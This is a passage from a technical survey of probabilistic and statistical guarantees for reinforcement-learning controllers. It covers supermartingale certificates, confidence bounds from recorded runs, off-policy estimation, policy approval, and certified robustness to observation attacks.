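- At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 in expectation.

For p = 0.9, V must rise at least tenfold before the system can reach an unsafe state. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below ever reaches 10 with probability at most 1/10. (Dividing V by 10 gives a function B with c = 0.) Because V steadily falls in expectation, as in a ranking supermartingale, each run must eventually enter the target or reach a state where V is at least 10, after at most 1/ε steps on average.

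Žikelić and colleagues trained V and the policy together as neural networks and checked V on a grid. As a comparison, they trained a ranking supermartingale, which proves only that the system reaches the target, and then worked out what success probability it happened to imply. These are the highest probabilities they could prove:

| Task | Ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
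| Linear system with two state variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% |

The true success probabilities may be higher, but a proof that allows a 7% to 10% chance of failure per run falls far short of the safety standard, even if each run lasts many hours.

In another experiment, the researchers started from poorly trained policies. With the policy fixed, they could not find a certificate for any of the three tasks. When training could also change the policy, they found one for the linear system (96.7%) and the obstacles (80.9%), but not for the pendulum. An engineer who has to certify a policy exactly as delivered cannot use this second method.

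For tasks without a target, Žikelić and colleagues suggest leaving the target empty, so that the certificate proves only safety. With ε = 0, it becomes an older certificate called a stochastic barrier function. But their grid check cannot verify a certificate with an empty target. To cover the states between grid points, the check requires V to fall by a minimum amount at every grid state outside the target. At the grid state where V is lowest, V cannot fall that far, because no nearby state is low enough. A target avoids this problem because the check skips the states in it, where V is lowest.

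A logic solver needs no grid, so it avoids the difficulty. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses such a solver to check neural certificates that bound the probability that a given event, such as a crash, ever happens.

### Staying in the target

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the system enters the target, but some systems also have to stay there, such as a satellite that must hold its orientation. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) adds conditions for staying in the target to the guarantee for systems that change continuously under random noise. Suppose V is at most α in some inner part of the target and has to reach β before the system can leave the target. The paper proves that once the system is in the inner part, it stays in the target forever with probability at least 1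 − α/β.

The printed conditions do not give a guarantee for unlimited time. They require V to fall on average everywhere in the target except in the inner part. Noise can repeatedly push the system out of the inner part, and each excursion may carry it out of the target. The ratio α/β limits only the risk of a single excursion. If every excursion carried a 1% risk, the chance of staying in the target through 1,000 of them would be about 0.004%. A guarantee for unlimited time needs a further condition, for example that V does not rise on average in the inner part either.

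### Requirements over endless runs

Engineers can write requirements on endless runs in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "always eventually in office A" means that the robot returns to office A again and again. Software translates such a formula into an automaton, a state machine that records which parts of the requirement are still open during the run. If the automaton's state is added to the system's state, every such requirement becomes a requirement that the combined system visit certain states infinitely often.

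*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for this class of requirements, but the certificate can only prove that a system meets them with probability 1. Two papers extended the approach to lower probabilities in 2025. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends any probability-1 certificate, as long as the requirement does not depend on any finite number of initial steps. The method finds a region that the system leaves with probability at most q, and proves that a run that stays inside meets the requirement with probability 1. The system then meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − q.

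A random walk from the other paper, by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, shows how this works. The position x starts between 2 and 3, and each step adds a random number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1. If x ever exceeds 100, it stops moving for good. The requirement is that x return to 0 or below infinitely often. Two functions are enough for a proof:

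- B(x) = exp(1.54 · (x − 100)) is at least 1 beyond 100 and does not rise on average before that. The chance of ever passing 100 is therefore at most exp(−1.54 · 97), or about 10^(−65).
- Between 0 and 100, x + 2 stays non-negative until the walk leaves this range, and it falls by 0.5 per step on average. The walk therefore cannot remain there forever.

Whenever the walk is between 0 and 100, it must return to 0 or below unless it passes 100. The requirement therefore holds with probability at least 1 − 10^(−65).

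Henzinger and colleagues use automata that sometimes have to guess. To check that the system eventually stays in a region forever, the automaton has to guess when the final stay has begun. If it never guesses, the provable lower bound on the probability is zero, no matter how often the system settles there. A poor guess can only reduce the bound, so the bound remains valid.

The software in both papers relies on polynomials, and Henzinger and colleagues tested theirs on random walks. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* also computes upper bounds, which show how much a lower bound could be improved. Neither method is designed for the large neural policies that reinforcement learning produces.

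### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already computes a function that can serve as a certificate for recurring requirements. Abate and colleagues, whose 2026 work on discounted value functions came up earlier for targets that the system never leaves, also cover targets to which it must keep returning. The reward is again one point per step in the target, and the certificate has the same form:

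W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

W has to fall by a fixed amount on average outside the target, but it may rise inside. For the plant (without explosions), let the target be the normal state and γ be 0.99:

| State | V | W | Expected W after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (target) | 95.46 | 4.54 | 4.59 |
| Faulty | 90.87 | 9.13 | 8.21 |

W falls by 0.92 in the faulty state, which proves that the plant returns to normal operation again and again with probability 1.

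As before, the theorem requires a single limit H on the expected time to the target. For the plant, H is 5, the average repair time. Because the system may leave the target again, the guaranteed fall per step is smaller than before, (1 − γ) · γ^(H − 1), which is 0.0096 for the plant. The plant does much better than this guarantee.

Without such an H, the value function can fail as a certificate even when a simple one exists. The earlier random walk, which moves towards 0 with probability 0.6, takes 5x steps on average to reach 0 from position x, so no single H covers all positions. Far from 0, V is almost zero and W is nearly flat, so the amount W falls per step shrinks towards zero. The position x is itself a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the walk always comes back to 0.

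For more complicated requirements, this reward design also depends on knowing the regions that the policy never leaves, and these are hard to compute. A second design avoids this by rewarding progress, penalising states in which the system still has to make a visit, and discounting only at steps that carry a reward or penalty. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. If the system is expected to spend at most 7 steps in penalised states before the next reward, a reward-to-penalty ratio of about 8.4 is enough for γ = 0.99. For 1,000 steps, the required ratio is about 2.3 million, which would make a learned value function hard to estimate accurately.

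Abate and colleagues tested both designs only on the finite grid world mentioned earlier and left experiments in continuous state spaces to future work. The method also gives a yes or no answer, not a probability. A separate calculation with the model checker PRISM showed that one of the rejected policies met its requirement in 83% of runs.

### From a probability to an amount of reward

These certificates work for endless runs because their proofs do not evaluate anything at a final step. The bound on how high a non-negative supermartingale rises holds for all steps at once, and the argument that the system returns to its target can be repeated after each visit. Reward martingales, however, require the certificate's value at the end of the run.

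None of the conditions include the operator's actual rewards, so the certificates cannot bound them. Suppose the plant's repairs succeed with probability 0.0002 per step instead of 0.2. A repair then takes 5,000 steps on average, and the plant is faulty 98% of the time. With 1 point per normal step and −10 per faulty step, the average reward is about −9.8 points per step. The plant still returns to normal operation infinitely often with probability 1, and W is still a valid certificate.

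An engineer who knows something about the rewards can turn a probability bound into a bound on expected reward. Let q be an upper limit on the probability that a controller fails within n steps. If the controller earns at least r points per step until it fails and never loses points afterwards, its expected reward over those n steps is at least r · n · (1 − q).

The earlier repair of the stuck robot's reward martingale needed a proved limit on the probability of never finishing, and a probability bound can also supply that. The function B above gives a limit of 10%, since no robot works forever.

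## Estimating a bound from recorded runs

An operator without a trusted model of the system can still derive a statistical bound from recorded runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the policy and the quantity. Training has to stop first. The operator also decides in advance on the starting conditions, the length of a run, the number of runs and the confidence level.
2. Record independent runs. Each one starts afresh, so nothing may carry over from the run before, such as a motor that is still warm.
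3. Compute an interval for the expected reward from the recorded totals.
4. Report the interval together with its confidence level and the test conditions. Runs in a simulator support a claim about the simulator only.

### Two hundred episodes

Hoeffding's inequality is enough for step 3 if every total lies between known limits a and b. With k runs and a permitted error probability of δ, the average of the runs lies within

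ε = (b − a) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

of the true expectation with probability at least 1 − δ.

One version of CartPole gives one point per step and stops after 200 steps, so each episode's total is between 0 and 200. For 200 episodes and 95% confidence, the square root is √(3.689/400) = 0.096, so the margin is 200 × 0.096, or about 19 points. If the episodes average 150, the expected reward is between about 131 and 169. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, and a margin of one point takes about 74,000.

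The formula uses only the range of possible totals, not how much the recorded ones vary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality instead, in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*. With 95% confidence, the recorded share of runs with totals at or below a threshold is within 0.096 of the true probability, for all thresholds at once. The lower limit on the expectation is the mean of the worst distribution within that margin, which is found by setting the best 9.6% of the recorded totals to 0. The upper limit is found by setting the worst 9.6% to 200.

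The DKW interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. If all 200 episodes scored exactly 150, it would run from 135.6 to 154.8, half the width of Hoeffding's. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) also uses the DKW inequality to bound quantiles and the average of the worst runs, so one set of episodes can support all these claims together.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a bad run. It uses the exact binomial distribution. For the tank controller with 20 bad runs out of 1,000, it lowers the upper limit from 0.059 to about 0.029. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with this interval, compared with 18,445 with Hoeffding's inequality.

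An engineer who relies on existing software should check which method it uses. Budde and colleagues surveyed the available tools and found none that was both valid and efficient for expected rewards. Several used a normal approximation that can be wrong far more often than its stated confidence allows.

### Totals without a limit

Both inequalities require an upper limit b on a run's total reward to bound the expectation from above. If a run stops after a fixed number of steps, b is that number times the largest reward per step. If the number of steps has no cap, the total may have no upper limit. For example, a machine that earns one point per step and stops with probability 1/2 after each step has an expected total of 2, but the total from a single run can be arbitrarily large.

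No statistical method can guarantee its confidence level for every unbounded distribution, because outcomes too rare to appear in the data can dominate the expectation, as in the betting game. Budde and colleagues prove that for a finite system, it is enough to know limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward, which together imply that very long runs are rare. But the resulting limits are impractical. For a system with five states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05, the calculation has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps.

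A lower limit is easier to obtain when rewards are never negative. The DKW calculation replaces the best totals with zero and doesn't use b, so the limit is valid however large a total could be. Budde and colleagues also prove that this limit approaches the true expectation as the number of runs grows.

For costs, the directions swap. An engineer can then use recorded runs to prove that the expected reward is *at most* some value, but cannot prove a lower limit without knowing the largest cost a run could incur. Data alone therefore cannot give the tank's operator an upper limit on the expected electricity bill, which is usually the limit an operator wants.

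### Episodes that did not finish

Suppose a machine earns one point per step and stops with probability 0.01 after each step, so its expected total is 100. If the test cuts every run off at 200 steps, 13.4% of runs are left unfinished. Counting only the points collected by the cutoff gives an expected average of 86.6. Dropping the unfinished runs gives 69.1, because those runs are the longest. More data does not correct either error, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

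If the points are earnings, both errors make the estimate too low, which is safe for a lower bound, but if they are costs, dropping the unfinished runs leaves out almost a third of the total. If the tank's pump jams permanently at the start of one run in fifty, the expected reward is minus infinity, but the runs that finish still average −4.5.

When the test has *truncated* a run, in Gymnasium's sense, the run's total reward is unknown. The operator can change the claim to "reward within the first 200 steps", for which every run is complete. If rewards are never negative, this also gives a lower bound on the full total.

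### Tasks without an end

For discounted reward, the missing part has a known limit. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the reward after the first H steps is worth at most

γ^H · r_max + γ^(H+1) · r_max + … = γ^H · r_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping each run after H = 1,000 steps omits at most 0.004 from the discounted total. That total lies between 0 and 100, so 200 runs give a Hoeffding margin of 9.6, and the cutoff adds another 0.004 to the upper bound. Stopping after 700 steps would raise the cutoff error to only 0.09 and shorten the running time by 30%. But with γ = 0.999, stopping after 1,000 steps can omit up to 368 of a possible 1,000 points, and reducing that to 0.004 takes about 12,400 steps.

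Average reward is harder to estimate from a single long run, because successive rewards are correlated. In the two-state plant, which earns 1 point per normal step and loses 10 per faulty one, a fault usually lasts several steps. With a fault probability of 0.01 and a repair probability of 0.2, the correlation between rewards t steps apart is (1 − 0.01 − 0.2)^t = 0.79^t. This makes the variance of a long average (1 + 0.79)/(1 − 0.79) = 8.5 times as large as for independent rewards. A log of 10,000 steps therefore estimates the average about as precisely as 1,170 independent observations would, and the approximate 95% margin is 0.13 points per step. Treating the steps as independent would understate the margin as 0.05.

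A recorded average is less reliable when the plant changes state more slowly. If faults and repairs are both 100 times less likely per step, the long-run average is still 0.476, but 10,000 steps are worth only about ten independent observations. A log of that length that starts in the normal state has a 37% chance of containing no fault. The recorded average is then exactly 1, and the log contains no variation from which the operator could notice the error.

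Without a model, engineers often cut the log into long blocks and treat the block averages as independent. This works only if the blocks are much longer than the system's memory, which can't be proved from the log. Using independent runs avoids this assumption. With 200 runs of 10,000 steps each, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the run averages, which must lie between −10 and 1. It gives a margin of 1.06 points per step for the expected average reward over the first 10,000 steps, which is too wide to show that this average is positive.

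Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, construct intervals for a discounted task from a growing stream of data. They estimate quantiles that approximate the distribution of the discounted total reward. The intervals narrow roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data if every state recurs with a positive long-run frequency. The method does not cover average reward.

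### Failures missing from the data

If n independent runs contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 200 runs that is 1.5%, so a policy that never failed in testing could still fail in an average of three out of every 200 future runs. Safety integrity level 1 requires a controller in continuous use to fail less than once per 100,000 hours. To show this at the same 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one machine.

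Missing failures distort estimates of reward too. Budde and colleagues give an example in which the expected reward is 1, but almost every run earns nothing and the value comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. A standard 95% normal interval computed from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which is roughly the probability that 500 runs include the rare outcome. When it is absent, every recorded total is identical and the interval has zero width.

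Hoeffding's inequality stays valid in such cases as long as a and b are the smallest and largest totals that could occur. The bound can be wrong if they are only the smallest and largest totals recorded. Suppose 200 CartPole episodes all score between 140 and 160. A range of 20 would give a margin of 1.9 points. But if 1.4% of episodes fail immediately with a total of 0, the expected total is 2.1 points lower than the average of the other episodes, and there is a 6% chance that 200 episodes include no failures.

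### Stopping early and choosing the best policy

An interval designed for a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee if the operator checks it after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this happens even with the Clopper–Pearson interval, because its width depends on the results so far. One valid alternative is to plan a few checks and divide the permitted error probability among them. With five checks at 1% each, the margin after 200 CartPole episodes is 23 points, compared with 19 for a single check at 5%.

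A confidence sequence allows any number of checks. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals that simultaneously contain the true value with the stated probability, and uses it to compare policies that make a single decision at a time. These intervals are somewhat wider than an interval designed for a single check. In Cheng and Zhang's setting, the width shrinks like √(log log n / n) rather than 1/√n.

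Choosing among policies creates a similar problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking the candidate that looks best favours those whose estimates are too optimistic. If ten policies have the same expected reward, a standard deviation of 40 points per run and 200 test runs each, the highest average will be about 4 points too high. The simplest remedy is to choose a policy first and then record 200 fresh runs of it.

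### Data from another policy

Testing a new policy on a working plant may be too risky, but the plant often has years of records from its old controller. If both policies choose actions at random with known probabilities, an engineer can reweight the old runs. The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step:

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

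The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the weight, and the method requires no model of the plant. The average of each run's weight times its total reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward.

The weights become unstable in long runs. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, show that if the factors at different steps are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight is the single-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two actions half the time, while the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each factor is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and its average square is 1.04. The table uses 10,000 recorded runs:

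| Steps per run | Average squared weight | Typical weight | Equivalent number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 6,756 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.13 | 198 |
| 200 | 2,551 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 500 | 330 million | 0.00004 | Less than 1 |

The average weight is always 1, so in long runs a few enormous weights balance thousands that are nearly zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound too loose to be useful, because the largest possible weight after 200 steps is about 7 × 10^15. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but also biased.

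More data cannot solve the problem if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. Suppose this happens in 10% of the new policy's runs, and totals lie between 0 and 200. The records contain nothing about those runs, so their average could be anywhere from 0 to 200. Even unlimited data can therefore only narrow the expected reward to a range 20 points wide. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this uncertainty as ordinary noise, because capping weights can make the estimate more stable but cannot recover the missing information. A deterministic neural policy with continuous actions will usually have this problem.

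For long-run averages, engineers can replace the product with a single ratio for each state and action. The ratio is the fraction of time the new policy spends there divided by the fraction for the old policy, and it does not grow with the length of the run. But nobody has observed the new policy's fractions, so a learning algorithm has to estimate them. The old data must also cover every state where the new policy spends time.

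*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) suggests checking coverage before relying on old data. The check estimates weights separately for each step and computes their effective sample size, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The data passes if this number is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and a related measure of coverage is low enough. Steier calls these thresholds practical defaults, not theoretical limits. The check also simulates the new policy in a learned model, so a poor model can let poor data pass.

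### A guarantee for the next run

Conformal prediction uses ranks instead of averages. If 199 recorded runs and one future run come from the same policy under the same conditions, the future total is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest recorded total is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of totals, even an unbounded one. Like a tail bound, the guarantee applies to the total of a single run and does not bound the expected total.

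An endless run never has a final total to rank, so Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, replace the discounted total with a pseudo-return. This is the sum of the discounted rewards from k recorded steps and γ^k times a random draw from a learned distribution of later rewards. They measure how far these pseudo-returns lie from the predicted value, and use the spread to set an interval for the discounted total of a new run. When the data come from another policy, they need weights for only k steps, which avoids the long products above.

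The learned part weakens the guarantee. For a target of 90%, the proved coverage tends to at least 90% minus two error terms as the data grows. One comes from errors in the weights, and the other is

√(2 · L · γ^k · W)

where L is the highest density of the true distribution and W is the error of the learned one. In their first example, γ is 0.8 and L is at most 0.24, while discounted totals average about 8. With k = 5 and an error W of only 0.1, this term is 0.125, so the guarantee falls to about 77% even if the weights are perfect.

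The measured results were much better. In 50 repetitions with recorded runs of 30 steps, coverage was close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, with or without a change of policy. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution covered too few of the true totals. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.8, which makes the task easy because rewards after step 30 count for almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, it would take 111 recorded steps to reduce the error term as much as five steps do with γ = 0.8.

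### A guarantee for the loss of one action

Prinster and colleagues consider an operator who has a safe policy and wants to replace it with a better but untested one. Their guarantee covers the expected loss of an action, where the loss is bounded, for example 1 if the action violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. It does not bound the total reward of a run.

The method limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe policy does. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time. A limit of 2 caps each action at twice its probability under the safe policy, which cuts the risky action to 20% and leaves the other action at 40%. After rescaling so the probabilities sum to 100%, the combined policy takes the risky action one third of the time. The algorithm starts with a strict limit and relaxes it step by step for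 as long as the loss estimated from reweighted data from earlier policies, plus a safety allowance, stays below a target α.

Because the algorithm chooses the limit based on the same data, the theorem adds a term for the resulting bias. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures the relative change in the chosen limit when one data point changes. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the software approximates them.

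The experiments covered medical question answering, the selection of training data and the design of artificial sequences that imitate problems in biology. In the sequence design experiments, more than 80% of the proposals soon violated the constraints without the method. The method let the researchers control that share directly. No experiment tested a controller over a long run. An engineer could treat an entire run as one action, but the ratio between the policies would then again be a product over all steps.

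### Deciding whether to approve a policy

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee about the decision to approve a policy. The operator first specifies a distribution of operating conditions, called a "contract", which was 70% normal and 30% stressful in the paper's tests. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions drawn from the contract. It fails in a condition if it gets a low score on a measure that combines constraint violations, severe outcomes and recovery time.

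For each policy, the system runs simulations near the boundary between success and failure, and a neural network uses the results to predict a risk between 0 and 1. The system then adds a safety margin derived from 500 other policies whose safety is known. It approves the policy if the sum is at most 0.05, rejects it if the prediction alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge.

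The theorem limits the probability that a policy is both approved and unsafe to 10%, but the share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the system approved only 20% of policies, half of those could be unsafe without violating the theorem. In simulations of papermaking and of a standard chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The system reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases.

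The theorem is less informative than it looks because of the formula for the margin. With 500 calibration policies, the margin is small enough for any policy to be approved only if at most 49 of the 500 are both unsafe and given a predicted risk below 0.95. This condition can be met if fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, but then approving every policy would also stay within the 10% limit. Otherwise, the network has to give most of the unsafe policies a predicted risk of at least 0.95.

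The theorem also requires the new policy to be a typical member of the same population as the 500. A team that trains many policies and submits its favourite violates this condition. The operating conditions must also match the contract. With a 30% mismatch, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with continual recalibration.

For one fixed policy, a simpler test needs no other policies. If the policy passes all of 59 independent trials drawn from the contract, its failure probability is below 5% with 95% confidence. But good policies often fail this test. A policy with a 1% failure probability has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 trials.

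Steier describes another approval rule, based on policy certificates, which differ from the certificates in earlier sections. At each training episode, the learning algorithm issues a certificate, a number U such that, with high probability, the current policy's expected reward is at most U below that of the best possible policy. Steier suggests deploying the policy only when U is below a chosen tolerance. Each certificate concerns the policy's expected reward, not the reward it earns in that episode. A small U also does not guarantee a good reward, because even the best possible policy may perform badly.

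Comparing a policy with every alternative takes far more data than evaluating it alone. For systems with finitely many states, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best grows like S · A · H³/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. Dividing each of CartPole's four variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 states. With two actions, 200 steps per episode and an ε of 20 points, the formula gives 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Estimating the reward of one fixed policy to about the same accuracy with Hoeffding's inequality took only 200 episodes.

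## Bounds under attack and with an inaccurate model

Guarantees from proofs and from recorded runs both assume that disturbances in service will follow the same distribution as in the model or the test. An attacker can break this assumption without making the disturbances larger. Suppose a vehicle measures its position in the lane with a random error spread evenly between −10 and +10 centimetres, and steers the wrong way only if the error exceeds 9.9 centimetres. Random errors cause this about once in 200 steps, but an attacker who can choose any error in the same range can cause it at every step.

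Zhi and colleagues mention attacks among the causes of sensor error, but their proof assumes that every error comes from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover attacks. The proof also assumes that the system's equations are exact, which is never true of a real plant.

### Smoothing a policy

One defence is to add random noise to the observations. A small disturbance then shifts the distribution of what the policy observes only slightly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses this idea to bound total reward. At each step the policy receives the observation plus fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which means the squared sizes of all disturbances may add up to at most B².

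Suppose the smoothed policy reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks. Under attack, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula is easiest to derive for a single reading. Shifting the noise upwards by B does the most damage if the policy succeeds exactly when the noise is below some threshold. For a success probability of p, that threshold is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). After the shift, the noise stays below it with the probability in the formula. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no other success region of probability p loses more.

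Over many steps, the attacker can watch the policy's actions, infer something about the noise and adapt. Kumar and colleagues prove that this ability to adapt doesn't worsen the bound. In the worst case, the attacker uses the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

Applying the formula at every reward threshold gives a lower bound on the expected reward. For example, a policy that earns 200 points in 95% of episodes and nothing in the rest has an expected reward of 190 points. With B = σ, the formula lowers the 95% to 74%, so the guaranteed expected reward is 148 points.

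The probability p has to come from recorded episodes, and the formula magnifies any uncertainty in it. Suppose all 10,000 recorded CartPole episodes reach the maximum of 200 points. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed expected rewards are:

| B/σ | With the DKW inequality | With Clopper–Pearson limits at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197 | 200 |
| 1 | 177 | 197 |
| 2 | 117 | 175 |
| 3 | 43 | 112 |
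| 5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Even a policy that never failed in testing therefore has almost no guarantee against an attack with a budget of 5σ. More noise would lower B/σ but also make the pole harder to balance.

In experiments on CartPole and a one-round version of the video game Pong, the certified reward of the smoothed policies was higher than the measured reward of unprotected policies under attack. The smoothed policies also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

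### Later reward certificates

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) replaces the separate thresholds with one optimisation problem. Its method, ReCePS, bounds how far an attack can move the distribution of runs, then finds the lowest expected reward within that bound. The budget again covers the whole episode. The problem reduces to choosing two numbers, and any allowed choice gives a valid bound on the reward, so ReCePS can use 1,000 episodes to choose the numbers and 10,000 fresh ones to compute the bound with 99% confidence. For CartPole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, against 0.039 seconds for the older method.

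The simplest measure of how far the attack moves the distribution is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With B = σ, the attack can move the distribution by at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.383. If totals lie between 0 and 200, the expected reward falls by at most 77 points. The policy that averaged 190 would then have a guarantee of 113, which is weaker than the earlier guarantee of 148. Using the hockey-stick divergence instead gives 148 again.

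Mu and colleagues' claim that their bound is always at least as tight as the older one cannot be true when the reward distribution is known exactly. In a one-step game whose reward falls as the noise rises, an attacker can push the expected reward down to the older bound, so no valid method that uses only the reward distribution can guarantee more. The higher values in their plots must come from the treatment of finite samples, coarse thresholds in the older method, or an error.

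Their printed limit on total variation is wrong, since it gives 1.87 for B = σ = 0.2, and total variation can't exceed 1. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives the correct formula, 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1, but its own printed limit for the hockey-stick divergence omits a factor that depends on σ, so in general it is too small unless σ = 0.5. An engineer should derive both limits again before using either method.

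Li and colleagues extend the certificate to a measure that gives more weight to bad runs:

(1/β) · ln E[exp(β · R)], with β below zero

The tank controller and the controller that loses 103 points in 1.5% of its runs both have an expected reward of −4.5, but with β = −0.05 the first scores −4.6 and the second scores −26. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation, but for the two measures of movement they use, the worst-case result of Kumar and colleagues extends the bound to attacks spread over the episode.

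Training with moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified reward, but too much risk aversion lowered it again. In a machine-maintenance problem, risk-averse policies repaired the machine earlier, which made their decisions less sensitive to a wrong reading of the machine's condition. Excessively cautious policies spent too much on repairs.

With earlier training methods, the certified reward drops rapidly to zero as the budget grows. To counter this, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train policies for certification by widening the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions. In one version of CartPole, this doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0.

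*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a different threat, an attacker who alters the training data.

### Per-step limits and long runs

A budget for the whole episode becomes less realistic as the episode gets longer, because the disturbance it allows per step shrinks while the error of a faulty or hijacked sensor does not. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.2 allows a disturbance of 0.014 per step over 200 steps, but only 0.0014 per step over 20,000.

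If the attacker can add a disturbance of size ε at every step, the budget needed to cover H steps is ε · √H. The bound on lost reward in *CROP* (2021), which limits disturbances per step, grows at the same rate. For σ = 0.2, ε = 0.02 and a policy that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack, the formula of Kumar and colleagues gives:

| Steps | Budget needed | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
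| 100 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 900 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.4% |

At 50 steps per second, the guarantee has practically disappeared after 50 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues saw a related failure when they extended Pong from one round to a full game, which ends when a player scores 21 goals. Their certificate became useless because it assumes that one disturbance can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, the rounds are almost independent, so the attacker has to disturb each one.

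Discounting preserves more of the guarantee under a permanent attack. The reward at step t depends only on the observations up to that step, which the attacker can have perturbed by at most ε · √t in total. If the policy in the example above earns one point per step with probability 0.99, its discounted reward is at least about 90 out of 100 for γ = 0.99, and about 420 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The corresponding lower bound on the average reward of an endless run is zero.

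Certifying each action separately avoids the growing budget. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, feed many noisy copies of each observation through the network and take the action with the most votes. With two actions and a vote of 90% to 10%, no disturbance smaller than 1.28σ can change the winner, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the disturbance stays below the limit for each state the run may visit, the attack has no effect, however long the run. But near a switch between actions, the vote may be 51% to 49%, which reduces the limit to 0.025σ. The limits also rely on estimated votes, so at 99.9% confidence per state, about one limit in 1,000 may be wrong.

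Sun and colleagues also showed that a weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. One of their smoothed agents scored 34.0 in the video game Freeway without an attack and 32.0 under a standard attack. An attack designed to account for the smoothing noise cut the score to 6.6.

Smoothing can greatly reduce reward even when nobody attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that adding the noise reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65%, and therefore recommends deploying the policies without it. The certificate then does not apply, because it covers only the smoothed policy.

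### A slightly wrong model

Now suppose nobody attacks, but the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. At every state, the true distribution of the next state differs from the model's by at most δ in total variation. Rewards lie between 0 and r_max.

Let V be the expected discounted reward in the model, V' its value in the real system, and D the largest difference between them at any state. Write E for the average over the model's next state and E' for the average over the real one. Then

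V(s) − V'(s) = γ · (E[V] − E'[V]) + γ · E'[V − V']

V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so moving a probability of δ changes its average by at most δ · r_max/(1 − γ). The last average is at most D. The same argument works with the sign reversed, so D ≤ γ · δ · r_max/(1 − γ) + γ · D, which gives

D ≤ γ · δ · r_max / (1 − γ)²

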